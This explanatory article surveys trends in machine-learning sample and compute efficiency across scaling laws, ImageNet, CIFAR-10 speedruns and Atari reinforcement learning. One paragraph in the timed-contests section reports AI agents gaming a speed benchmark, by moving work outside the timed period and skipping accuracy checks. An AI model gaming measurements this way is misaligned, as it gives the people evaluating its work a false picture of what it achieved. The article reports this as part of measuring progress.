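# Historical trends in sample efficiency and what they imply for rapid capability gains

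## What sample efficiency and compute efficiency measure

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, measures how few examples a machine-learning system needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency measures how few arithmetic operations the system needs to reach that level. A sample is one unit of experience, such as a labelled picture in image recognition, a fragment of text in language modelling, or a single step of the game in game playing.

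Both kinds of efficiency have risen quickly since about 2012, and the pace bears on how suddenly AI could improve. If better methods can substitute for more hardware or data, a series of them could raise capability before anyone builds a new data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses the term software progress for the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Its newsletter argues that an informed view on whether automated AI research would speed itself up requires understanding software progress.

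### How a model learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, a program feeds it an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Each adjustment of the parameters is called an update, and one full pass through a data set is called an epoch.

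Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and continues with fine-tuning on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. Fine-tuning often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high one. The reward may be a game score, a passed software test, or the output of a second model trained to imitate human ratings. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports a model with a trillion parameters that was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, then trained with reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

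A trained model can also pick up a task from its input alone, without any change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) calls this in-context learning. The user puts worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests, and the model continues the pattern.

### The two definitions

Let S(A, T, τ) be the number of samples that algorithm A needs to reach score τ on task T. Then

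sample efficiency = 1 / S(A, T, τ).

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used this definition, which holds the score fixed and compares the number of samples needed to reach it. Reaching the same score with half as many samples is easy to interpret. If the number of samples is fixed instead, it is unclear what a doubled score means, since points may be easy to earn at one stage of a game and very hard to earn at another.

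Compute efficiency is defined in the same way, as 1 / C(A, T, τ), where C(A, T, τ) is the number of arithmetic operations that A needs during training. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since a reference date. If a new method reaches a given score with a quarter of the operations that methods needed at the reference date, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method does what would once have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This calculation is only accurate if the gain is the same for small and large runs. Epoch AI points out that it need not be, because some changes help more as training compute grows.

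### Counting operations and predicting error

For language models a short formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, which adds four. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the 6ND estimate with a detailed count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two agreed to within about 10 percent.

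Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step sends each token through only a few of the network's many blocks. Their compute scales with the active parameters rather than the total, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Kimi K2 activates 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, so its pretraining took about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would overstate this figure by a factor of 31.

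How well a model predicts text also follows a formula, at least approximately. The standard measure is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent in a typical (geometric mean) case. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted

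L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on finite data. A and B set how large these added losses are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. (This A is a constant, unrelated to the algorithm A above.) A formula like this is called a scaling law.

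The published constants were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values less accurate. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The exponents are fairly secure, with standard errors of 0.02, but B is much less certain, with a standard error of 1293. With β at 0.366, halving the data penalty takes between six and seven times as many tokens.

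Rearranging the formula gives S directly. For a model of size N to reach loss τ, it needs

S = [B / (τ − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

tokens, and 6NS operations. A larger N makes S smaller, which agrees with the finding of Kaplan and colleagues that large models need fewer samples than small ones to reach the same performance, though no increase in size removes the data penalty itself.

### How the two efficiencies come apart

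Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens using about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. With the corrected constants, the formula gives it a loss of 2.00. A model with 70 billion parameters would need roughly 630 billion tokens to reach the same loss, but only 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model therefore has nearly twice the compute efficiency and less than half the sample efficiency. Which model is better depends on whether text or hardware is in short supply. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of the smaller size, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

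Reinforcement learning agents often gain sample efficiency by using more computation. For example, one agent might reach a target score in a game after a million steps, with one update per step. A second agent that stores its steps and replays each one ten times might reach the same score after 250,000 steps, but with 2.5 million updates. The second agent's sample efficiency is four times higher, but if updates account for nearly all the computation, its compute efficiency is two and a half times lower.

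In both cases, total compute is the number of samples multiplied by the compute spent on each. A gain in sample efficiency therefore reduces total compute only if compute per sample rises by a smaller factor. In the replay example, compute per sample rose tenfold while sample efficiency rose fourfold. Dorner describes a real instance, in which researchers retuned Rainbow, an algorithm for playing Atari video games, to update its network more often. It then needed less than a tenth of the samples on a set of Atari games, but one version used 32 times as much compute per sample, which brought total compute to about three times the original.

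Training for fewer epochs can reduce total compute even when each epoch takes more. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the image classifier GoogLeNet matched the accuracy of its predecessor AlexNet in one eleventh of the epochs. Each epoch took about 2.6 times as much compute, so the net compute saving was 4.3 times. They count fewer epochs as data efficiency. This usage is looser than the definition above, because every epoch repeats the same images, so needing fewer epochs doesn't mean needing fewer images. In the replay example, S counts distinct steps of the game, however often the agent trains on them.

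*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) measures sample efficiency and compute efficiency separately for one method. Latent feedback passes the network's top-layer result for one token into the input for the next, which raises the compute needed to train on each token by a factor of about 1.2. The paper reports a data multiplier (how much more distinct text an ordinary model of the same size needs to match the method over the same number of epochs) and a compute multiplier (how much more compute the ordinary model needs given the same text). With 50 distinct tokens per parameter and a single epoch, a 271-million-parameter model with latent feedback needed 16 percent less text than an ordinary model. But when compute was limited to what an ordinary model uses in one epoch, the method did worse than ordinary training unless there were more than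 about 75 distinct tokens per parameter. With 400 tokens per parameter and a compute budget of two ordinary epochs, it saved nearly half the compute. One method can therefore have several efficiency gains, and a single figure means little unless the conditions of the measurement are also reported.

### From a total gain to a doubling time

Studies report progress in different forms: a total gain over some period, a yearly factor, or a doubling time. Converting between them takes one logarithm. If efficiency rises by a factor G over t months, it has doubled log₂G times, and

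doubling time = t / log₂G.

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in compute efficiency for image classifiers over seven years. That is about 5.5 doublings (log₂44) in 84 months, or one every 15 to 16 months. Because the gains compound, the yearly factor is the seventh root of 44, about 1.7, rather than 44 divided by seven, which is more than six.

The time it takes efficiency to double is also the time it takes for the compute or data needed to reach a given level of performance to halve. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means compute efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Kimi (2026) reported that its K3 model converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its earlier K2, released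 a year before. That corresponds to a doubling time of about nine months, though a comparison of two models is not enough to establish a trend.

| Doubling time | Gain in one year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8× | about 33,000× |
| 6 months | 4× | about 1,000× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 180× |
| 12 months | 2× | 32× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | about 13× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | about 6× |

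Small disagreements about the doubling time compound into very large disagreements about the total gain. Over five years, estimates of 8 and 16 months imply gains that differ by a factor of more than thirteen.

### Three things called learning speed

Saying that AI "learns slowly" or "learns fast" can mean any of three things, and people often switch between them when they argue about sudden progress.

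S measures how much experience a network needs during training to reach a given standard. By this measure GPT-3, the model that Brown and colleagues tested, was a slow learner, since its training took 300 billion tokens.

Learning within a task happens after training, while the network's parameters stay fixed. GPT-3 did this quickly, often picking up a new task from a few dozen examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) treats adaptation within a context as an inner loop that emerges from the outer loop of training, so the quick adaptation depends on slow training. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. Either way, the number of examples in the prompt does not indicate how many were used in training.

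A doubling time describes how fast the research field, meaning people and, increasingly, AI systems, finds methods with a lower S or C, rather than how fast any individual network learns. A field can double its sample efficiency every year while each new network still starts from random parameters and needs far more text than a person could read. The claim that machines need too much data is therefore consistent with the claim that AI is improving very fast.

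### What any single figure depends on

Every efficiency figure depends on A, T and τ, and changing the task or the threshold can change the figure a good deal. Dorner estimates that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari games and every 4 to 9 months on controlling simulated bodies from camera images. Much of the spread within each range comes from the choice of target score.

The choice of threshold matters most where further training brings little improvement. In the corrected loss formula, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 630 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.00 and 1.4 trillion to reach 1.97, so S more than doubles for an improvement of little more than one percent. Hernandez and Brown found the same effect in their baseline, AlexNet, which trained for 90 epochs but was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the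 measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

The notation also omits what the learner knew at the start. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues trained some networks on Python code from scratch and others on ordinary text first. For a network of 40 million parameters with 300,000 characters of Python to learn from, training on text first had the same effect as adding about a thousand times that much Python. The multiplier shrank as the amount of Python grew, and the smallest networks with the most Python did worse if they had trained on text first.

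This is a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency if S includes only Python. A count of everything the network had ever processed would show a loss, because the text came from a collection of 24 billion characters, about eighty times the roughly 300 million characters of Python that it replaced. For someone with plenty of text and very little code, the Python count is the useful one.

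## Trend studies of image recognition

The two main studies of efficiency trends in image recognition both use ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and scored their programs on the same test images. The usual score is top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the program's five best guesses include the right category. Top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 16.4 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won, and to 2.25 percent in 2017. A trained person's top-5 error is about 5 percent.

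Error rates alone are a poor guide to efficiency because later networks often used more computation. To measure efficiency, researchers have to hold accuracy fixed or adjust for the compute each network used.

### Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, held accuracy fixed. They trained open-source versions of well-known networks on ImageNet, with few changes to the suggested settings, and recorded how many epochs each needed to match the 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. They calculated training compute by multiplying the number of epochs by the 1.28 million images per epoch and the operations per image.

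According to the table OpenAI published with the study, the least compute used to reach this target fell from about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet in 2012 to 6 × 10¹⁵ for EfficientNet-b0 in 2019. This is the 44-fold gain, or a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

| Network | Year | Epochs to reach target | Compute per image (AlexNet = 1) | Total saving |
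|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.74 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.18 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.18 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.5 | 44× |

The total compute needed for training fell fairly steadily, but the number of epochs did not. ShuffleNet needed three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet had three years earlier, and used less compute overall only because it took so little to process each image.

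Small training choices also changed the results considerably. The suggested settings cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) sharply after 30 epochs, and many networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31. When Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate decline smoothly, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, with little effect on final accuracy. EfficientNet's designers produced its figure by rerunning the network with one epoch of warm-up (an opening phase with a low learning rate) instead of the usual five, which alone would have exceeded the four epochs in the table.

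Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the 92.9 percent top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. EfficientNet-b1 matched it with about a tenth of the compute, and they put the doubling time at 17 months. The agreement with the 16-month estimate is encouraging, but the 17-month figure comes from a single pair of networks.

### Fitting a trend to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, trained nothing themselves. They collected the published ImageNet results of more than a hundred networks, with the year, training compute and number of training images for each, and fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy P:

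P ≈ σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Compute and images are both measured relative to AlexNet's. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and because P is a product, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. When C and D are both large, the error is roughly e^−C + e^−D, a compute penalty plus a data penalty, similar to those in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The year terms represent progress by letting a later network do more with the same compute or images.

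The halving time follows from the coefficients. Each passing year adds α_year to C, while doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2, so a year of progress is worth one doubling of compute when the two are equal. In general,

halving time in years = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year.

The fitted values, 0.154 and 0.159, give about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many resampled versions of their data, which gave a mean of 9 months and a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a similar figure for text, 8 months, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

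The same calculation for data gives a much less certain result. The point estimates of β_year and β_data imply that networks became about 1.5 times more data-efficient every year. But the 95 percent interval runs from a yearly loss of more than a third to a nearly fourfold gain, so the fit is consistent with no progress.

To estimate how much each factor contributed to the fall in error, Erdil and Besiroglu changed the year, the compute and the data one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the effect of each. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, compute-saving innovations accounted for about 60 percent of the fall, data-saving innovations for 5 percent, and greater compute for the other 35 percent. For ViT-e, a much larger and more recent network, compute-saving innovations accounted for 36 percent, data-saving ones for about 6 percent, and more compute and more images for the rest.

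### Why the two estimates differ

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap between the 9-month and 16-month estimates to the low target in the earlier study. Old networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes new algorithms look less important. They may be unable to reach a hard target however much compute they use, and then almost all the progress looks algorithmic.

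Their own figures suggest that this matters less than they imply. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for a top-1 target of 60 percent, 6.7 months for 80 percent, 5.4 months for 84 percent and 0.7 months for 88 percent. Most of that roughly tenfold spread comes from the 88 percent target, which was close to the best accuracy of the time. At 60 percent, slightly below AlexNet's level, their halving time is still only half that of Hernandez and Brown. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target and found slightly slower progress.

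Their other explanation is that retraining misses improvements in the software that runs networks on graphics chips. But faster software performs the same operations in less time, so it doesn't change the number of operations. It could affect the estimates only for networks whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time, often by assuming that the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed.

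The larger effect of retraining is probably that it improves the old networks. Hernandez and Brown believed that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original, which would shrink the measured gain. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations, so their early networks did not benefit from such improvements. Chance could also explain the whole difference, since 16 months is well inside the interval from 4 to 25 months.

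### Fewer operations or fewer images?

Neither study provides much evidence about sample efficiency. In Hernandez and Brown's tests, EfficientNet reached the target after processing about 5 million images, counting repeats, and AlexNet after 115 million, but both trained on the same 1.28 million distinct images.

Erdil and Besiroglu included the number of images in their formula, but much of the progress they studied happened on the standard ImageNet set. Because the number of images varied so little, they had to add prior assumptions to keep the data coefficients realistic. Without these assumptions, about 5 percent of the resampled fits gave unrealistic values. Their conclusion that algorithms mainly save compute therefore rests on much better evidence about compute than about data.

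They also cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that comes closer to measuring sample efficiency. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. The original data had apparently been lost, so he drew the same number of training images, 7,291, from a later collection. The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images. He then added modern techniques, including a different error measure, small random shifts of the images, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Mistakes fell to 32 with the same number of training images, although training took 80 epochs instead of 23.

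Karpathy also trained the old version on 50,000 images, and it still made 54 mistakes. Modern methods did better with 7,291 images than the old ones did with nearly seven times as many, so sample efficiency at an error rate of 54 in 2,007 rose at least that much in 33 years. That is at least one doubling every 12 years. The true pace could be much faster, because Karpathy did not look for the smallest training set with which modern methods could match the old result. On the other hand, Karpathy judged each change by its results on the same test images, so the final score may look better than it should.

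The number of labels a network needs can differ from the number of images. In ImageNet the two are equal, because every training image has one label. In self-supervised training, the network first learns from unlabelled images, for example by filling in parts that the training program has hidden, and only then learns the category names from a smaller labelled set. This can save a great deal of human labelling, but the total number of images, including unlabelled ones, may well go up. The Python experiment in the previous section had the same structure, with ordinary text in place of unlabelled images.

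### Timed contests up to 2026

Recent publications still use the older estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes the 44-fold figure, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on the work of Erdil and Besiroglu. But these estimates are based on networks from 2022 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from contests to train a network as quickly as possible.

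The most active trend study uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories, of which 50,000 are for training. It aims to reach 94 percent accuracy, about the human level, in the shortest time on one Nvidia A100 chip. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) started with a recipe that took 45 epochs, or passes through the training images, and reduced that to 9.9. The largest single reduction, to 21 epochs, came from setting the network's first layer in advance using statistics of small patches of the training images. Every version trained on all 50,000 images.

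Jordan notes that the best method of 2011 reached only 80.5 percent accuracy and used 26 times as much compute as the new method. A 26-fold gain in 13 years would be one doubling every 33 months. This understates progress, since the new method is also far more accurate.

The record times show a similar pace. They fell from about 10.4 seconds in 2019, which Jordan converted from a time on an older chip, to 6.3 seconds in 2023 and 3.29 in 2024. A later version in Jordan's *cifar10 airbench* takes 2.59 seconds, and Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports 1.98 seconds for a program from Hiverge. Fulcrum gave the task to several AI models, and Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, cut the time to 1.83 seconds by training on shrunken images first. The time fell 5.7-fold in about seven years, again close to one doubling in speed every 33 months, or half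 the pace that Hernandez and Brown found on ImageNet.

That slower pace is hard to interpret, because fewer people compete on CIFAR-10 than once worked on ImageNet, and the records measure time rather than compute. Jordan gained 14 percent by compiling the program, which left the arithmetic essentially unchanged. AI agents have also saved time in ways unrelated to learning. Fable's program at first appeared 22 percent faster than Hiverge's, but Fulcrum put the gain at 7.6 percent after discounting tricks such as moving work outside the timed period. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents cut the time to 96 percent accuracy from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds, partly by skipping accuracy checks during training.

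Jordan's tests also complicate the usual practice of multiplying gains. One technique, which initially makes most layers pass their input through unchanged, saved 3 epochs when Jordan added it to the 21-epoch recipe. Removing it from the final 9.9-epoch recipe added 2.9 epochs. The two savings are almost equal in epochs, but the first is 14 percent of 21 epochs and the second is 23 percent of the 12.8 epochs needed without the technique. Most of the other techniques behaved the same way, so the percentage gain from a technique depends on when people adopt it.

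Timed contests on ImageNet measured improvements in algorithms and hardware together. In Stanford DAWN's DAWNBench contest, one entry in September 2018 reached 93 percent top-5 accuracy in about 19 minutes on 64 graphics chips, and another in March 2020 took 2 minutes 38 seconds on 16 cloud servers. Hernandez and Brown point out that the cost of this task fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, whereas they found only a tenfold reduction in operations at nearly the same accuracy. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips contributed to the larger figure. A newer contest, AlgoPerf, avoids this problem by fixing the hardware and timing each method on several tasks. *Accelerating neural network training* reports that the top methods in its first round still performed well when the tasks changed.

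### What a fixed target leaves out

Hernandez and Brown use AlexNet's performance as a fixed target, so their 44-fold gain excludes the progress that first made that performance possible. They think new capabilities account for more of the field's progress than later efficiency gains do, and that 44-fold may therefore be a large underestimate.

Their method also counts only the final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search through many possible networks, and the total excludes the compute used for that search. This is the right way to count for someone who reuses the finished design, but it understates the compute needed to find the improvement.

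Measuring progress against an old, easy target can also miss methods that help only at large scale. Karpathy tested a small version of the transformer, the design behind most language models and many recent image classifiers, on the 1989 digits. It did worse than the older type of network with about the same compute, so a study that used only the digit task would have counted the transformer as a step backwards.

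A rate for one benchmark also does not carry over to other tasks. Hernandez and Brown applied their method to machine translation and found a doubling time of 6 months over three years, compared with 16 months for ImageNet.

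## Trend studies of reinforcement learning

The image studies reveal little about sample efficiency because most of the networks learned from the same photographs. Reinforcement learning offers better evidence because its agents gather their own experience by acting, and many papers include a training curve. The curve plots an agent's score against the number of steps it has taken, so it shows how many samples the agent needed to reach a given score.

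### Sample counts from published curves

Dorner collected such curves for three groups of tasks. One group is 57 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, which agents play from screen images. In the other two, agents control simulated bodies, such as a two-legged "cheetah" that has to run. The agent receives the state of the simulation directly in state-based control, and sees only camera images in pixel-based control.

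To compare Atari games, researchers convert points into a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Dorner set his Atari targets at the median scores of four older agents: DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, and three of its successors. Random play scores 0, and a score of 1 matches professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours.

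For each paper, Dorner noted the number of samples at which the curve first crossed the target, and the fewest samples any agent had needed up to that date. Dorner then fitted an exponential to these record lows to estimate the doubling time. A paper that set no record still adds a point to the fit, so a long period without a new record slows the estimated trend.

| Tasks | Target | Doubling time |
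|---|---|---|
| Atari | DQN's score | 11 months |
| Atari | Double DQN's score | 10 months |
| Atari | Dueling DQN's score | 15 months |
| Atari | C51's score | 18 months |
| State-based control | various | 5 to 24 months, average 11 |
| Pixel-based control | various | 4 to 9 months, average 5 |

The most extreme estimates are the least reliable. The record for matching C51 changed only once in three years, and the pixel-based benchmark dates from 2018, so its trend covers a short period. Dorner points out that if the trend on one pixel-based task, making a simulated body walk, continued, an agent would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. On the full set of Atari games, the sample-efficiency record dated from 2018, and Dorner found no improvement in 2020.

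Researchers also used far more samples over this period. The largest Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game (about 39 days of play) to 90 billion (more than 47 years). The best median score doubled every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, but only every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation.

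### Early agents had little reason to save samples

One Atari simulator can produce more than 6,000 frames per second, so the designers of early agents had little reason to limit how many frames they used. If later designers cared more about sample efficiency, part of the trend reflects a change in priorities rather than better methods. This effect can be large. The retuned version of Rainbow, which came two years after the original, needed less than a tenth of the data, mainly because of new settings.

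Dorner accepts that interest in saving samples has probably grown, but argues that if the effect were large, the early agents should have needed many more samples than the fitted trend implies, and they generally did not. This is good evidence against a sudden change of priorities, but a gradual one could produce the same steady trend. Rerunning the old algorithms with settings chosen to save samples would be a better test. Dorner recommends this but did not attempt it, because results in reinforcement learning are hard to reproduce.

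The counts also leave out the samples that designers use while developing an agent. Dorner's example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Training the final design from scratch took less than a third as long as the original training, during which the designers kept changing the network.

### Two hours of Atari

Since 2019, most work on sample efficiency in Atari has used the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so this amounts to 1.85 hours of play per game, about as much practice as the human testers had. The benchmark fixes the number of samples and compares scores, so it doesn't directly give a doubling time.

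| Agent | Year | Mean score | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 14 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 |

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human testers on both mean and median score. BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), raised the mean but not the median. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the highest figures for both. The individual game scores in its table give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, so the published figures are somewhat off, but the ranking stays the same.

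Ye and colleagues also compare two agents with nearly equal scores. On the same 26 games, DQN had a mean score of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 after 200 million frames. EfficientZero did about as well with 400,000 frames, a 500-fold reduction. Sample efficiency therefore doubled nine times between early 2015 and late 2021, or once every nine months, slightly faster than Dorner's range for Atari. But the comparison covers only two agents on an easier set of games, and DQN may have reached its final score long before its last frame.

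Progress on the benchmark appears to have slowed since 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero V2 as the record holder, and *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reported a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their predictions, which raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) from 0.84 to 0.96. To save compute, they ran BBF with a quarter of the updates it needs to perform best. The 0.96 is not a record, since *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists BBF at 1.045.

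Some recent work instead tries to share learning between games. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes a single agent that plays all 26 games and has a higher mean score than 26 agents of an earlier design, each trained on one game.

### Which games stay hard

The averages obscure large differences between games. EfficientZero V2 scores nearly 14 times the human level in Breakout and more than 12 times in Demon Attack, and these two games account for over a third of its mean. It scores below human level in 11 of the 26 games.

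In several games, no agent in Wang and colleagues' comparison comes close to the human testers' scores. The best human-normalised score is about 1 percent in Private Eye, 5 percent in Seaquest, 14 percent in Amidar and 19 percent in Alien.

Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, is hard for a different reason. *DyMoDreamer* explains that the agent earns a point only by getting all the way across, which random movement almost never achieves within the allowed steps. An agent that never scores has nothing to learn from. EfficientZero V2 scored zero, while the much older SimPLe scored 20 points against the testers' 30. Chance greatly affects the scores. In *NASDAQ* (2026), five runs of one agent averaged 13 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 25.

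Human players have an advantage because they already know what roads and cars are, but general knowledge alone may not be enough for an AI model to play well. *AtariBench* (2026) compared models that process text and images, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with agents trained on individual games. The specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games.

### How replay, world models and planning save samples

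The simplest way to save samples is replay, or training repeatedly on stored steps. Each stored step consists of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. DQN learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action a in state s. Each update moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q appears in the target as well, so an old step can teach something new once the network's estimates have improved.

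DQN makes one update for every four steps, while BBF does best with eight updates per step. Updating this often can make a network fit its few stored steps too closely. BBF periodically resets part of its network to prevent this.

Old steps also become misleading because they record what happened when the agent played worse. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer of the actual rewards that followed an old step and estimates the rest with a world model, a learned simulator of the game. The model compresses the screen into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them.

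Learning this model from rewards alone would be slow, because each reward is a single number, often zero. EfficientZero also compares its predicted next state with the state computed from the actual next screen. That comparison involves at least several hundred numbers, so the model learns from every step, even when the agent scores no points. Removing the comparison lowered the mean score from 1.94 to 0.88 and the median from 1.09 to 0.34, a larger drop than removing either of the agent's other two main innovations.

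A world model lets the agent plan. Before each move, EfficientZero tries out sequences of actions in the model, looks further along the promising ones, and estimates the total reward each would bring. This search usually finds a better action than the network's initial choice. The network then learns to choose that action directly, so each real step provides an improved example to imitate.

The Dreamer agents instead use their world model for practice. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes DreamerV3's procedure. The agent plays the game, stores its experience, and uses it to train a world model that predicts the next state, the reward and whether the game continues. Then it picks a stored state and plays on from there inside the model. One network chooses the actions and a second estimates the reward they will eventually bring, and both improve without any more steps in the real game.

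DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a graded series of easier tasks, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Finding a diamond requires a long sequence of subtasks, such as gathering wood and making tools. Every DreamerV3 agent found one within 100 million steps, whereas experienced human players need about 20 minutes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally.

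*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. It learned a world model from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model instead of the real game. It clearly outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, with a hundredth of the data. Unlike DreamerV3, however, Dreamer 4 did not have to discover for itself how to obtain a diamond, because the recordings showed people making progress in the game.

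### The compute cost, and whether imagined practice counts

These savings usually require more computation. In the test by Feigenbaum and colleagues, the five-copy version of BBF took about eight times as much computation as a single copy. Each of the five networks learns from the average prediction of all five, which requires 25 predictions where BBF makes one. Making BBF's network about five times larger instead took 14 times as much computing time and lowered the score to 0.72. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

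Better methods can reduce this computation. EfficientZero V2 scores higher than BBF with a smaller network and fewer updates per step. Even so, *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) found that both agents take much longer to reach a given score than an agent built for speed. On Atari, where a simulator can produce the allowed 400,000 frames in about a minute, it is usually faster to collect more experience. Using more computation to learn from less experience makes more sense for a robot, which cannot practise faster than real time.

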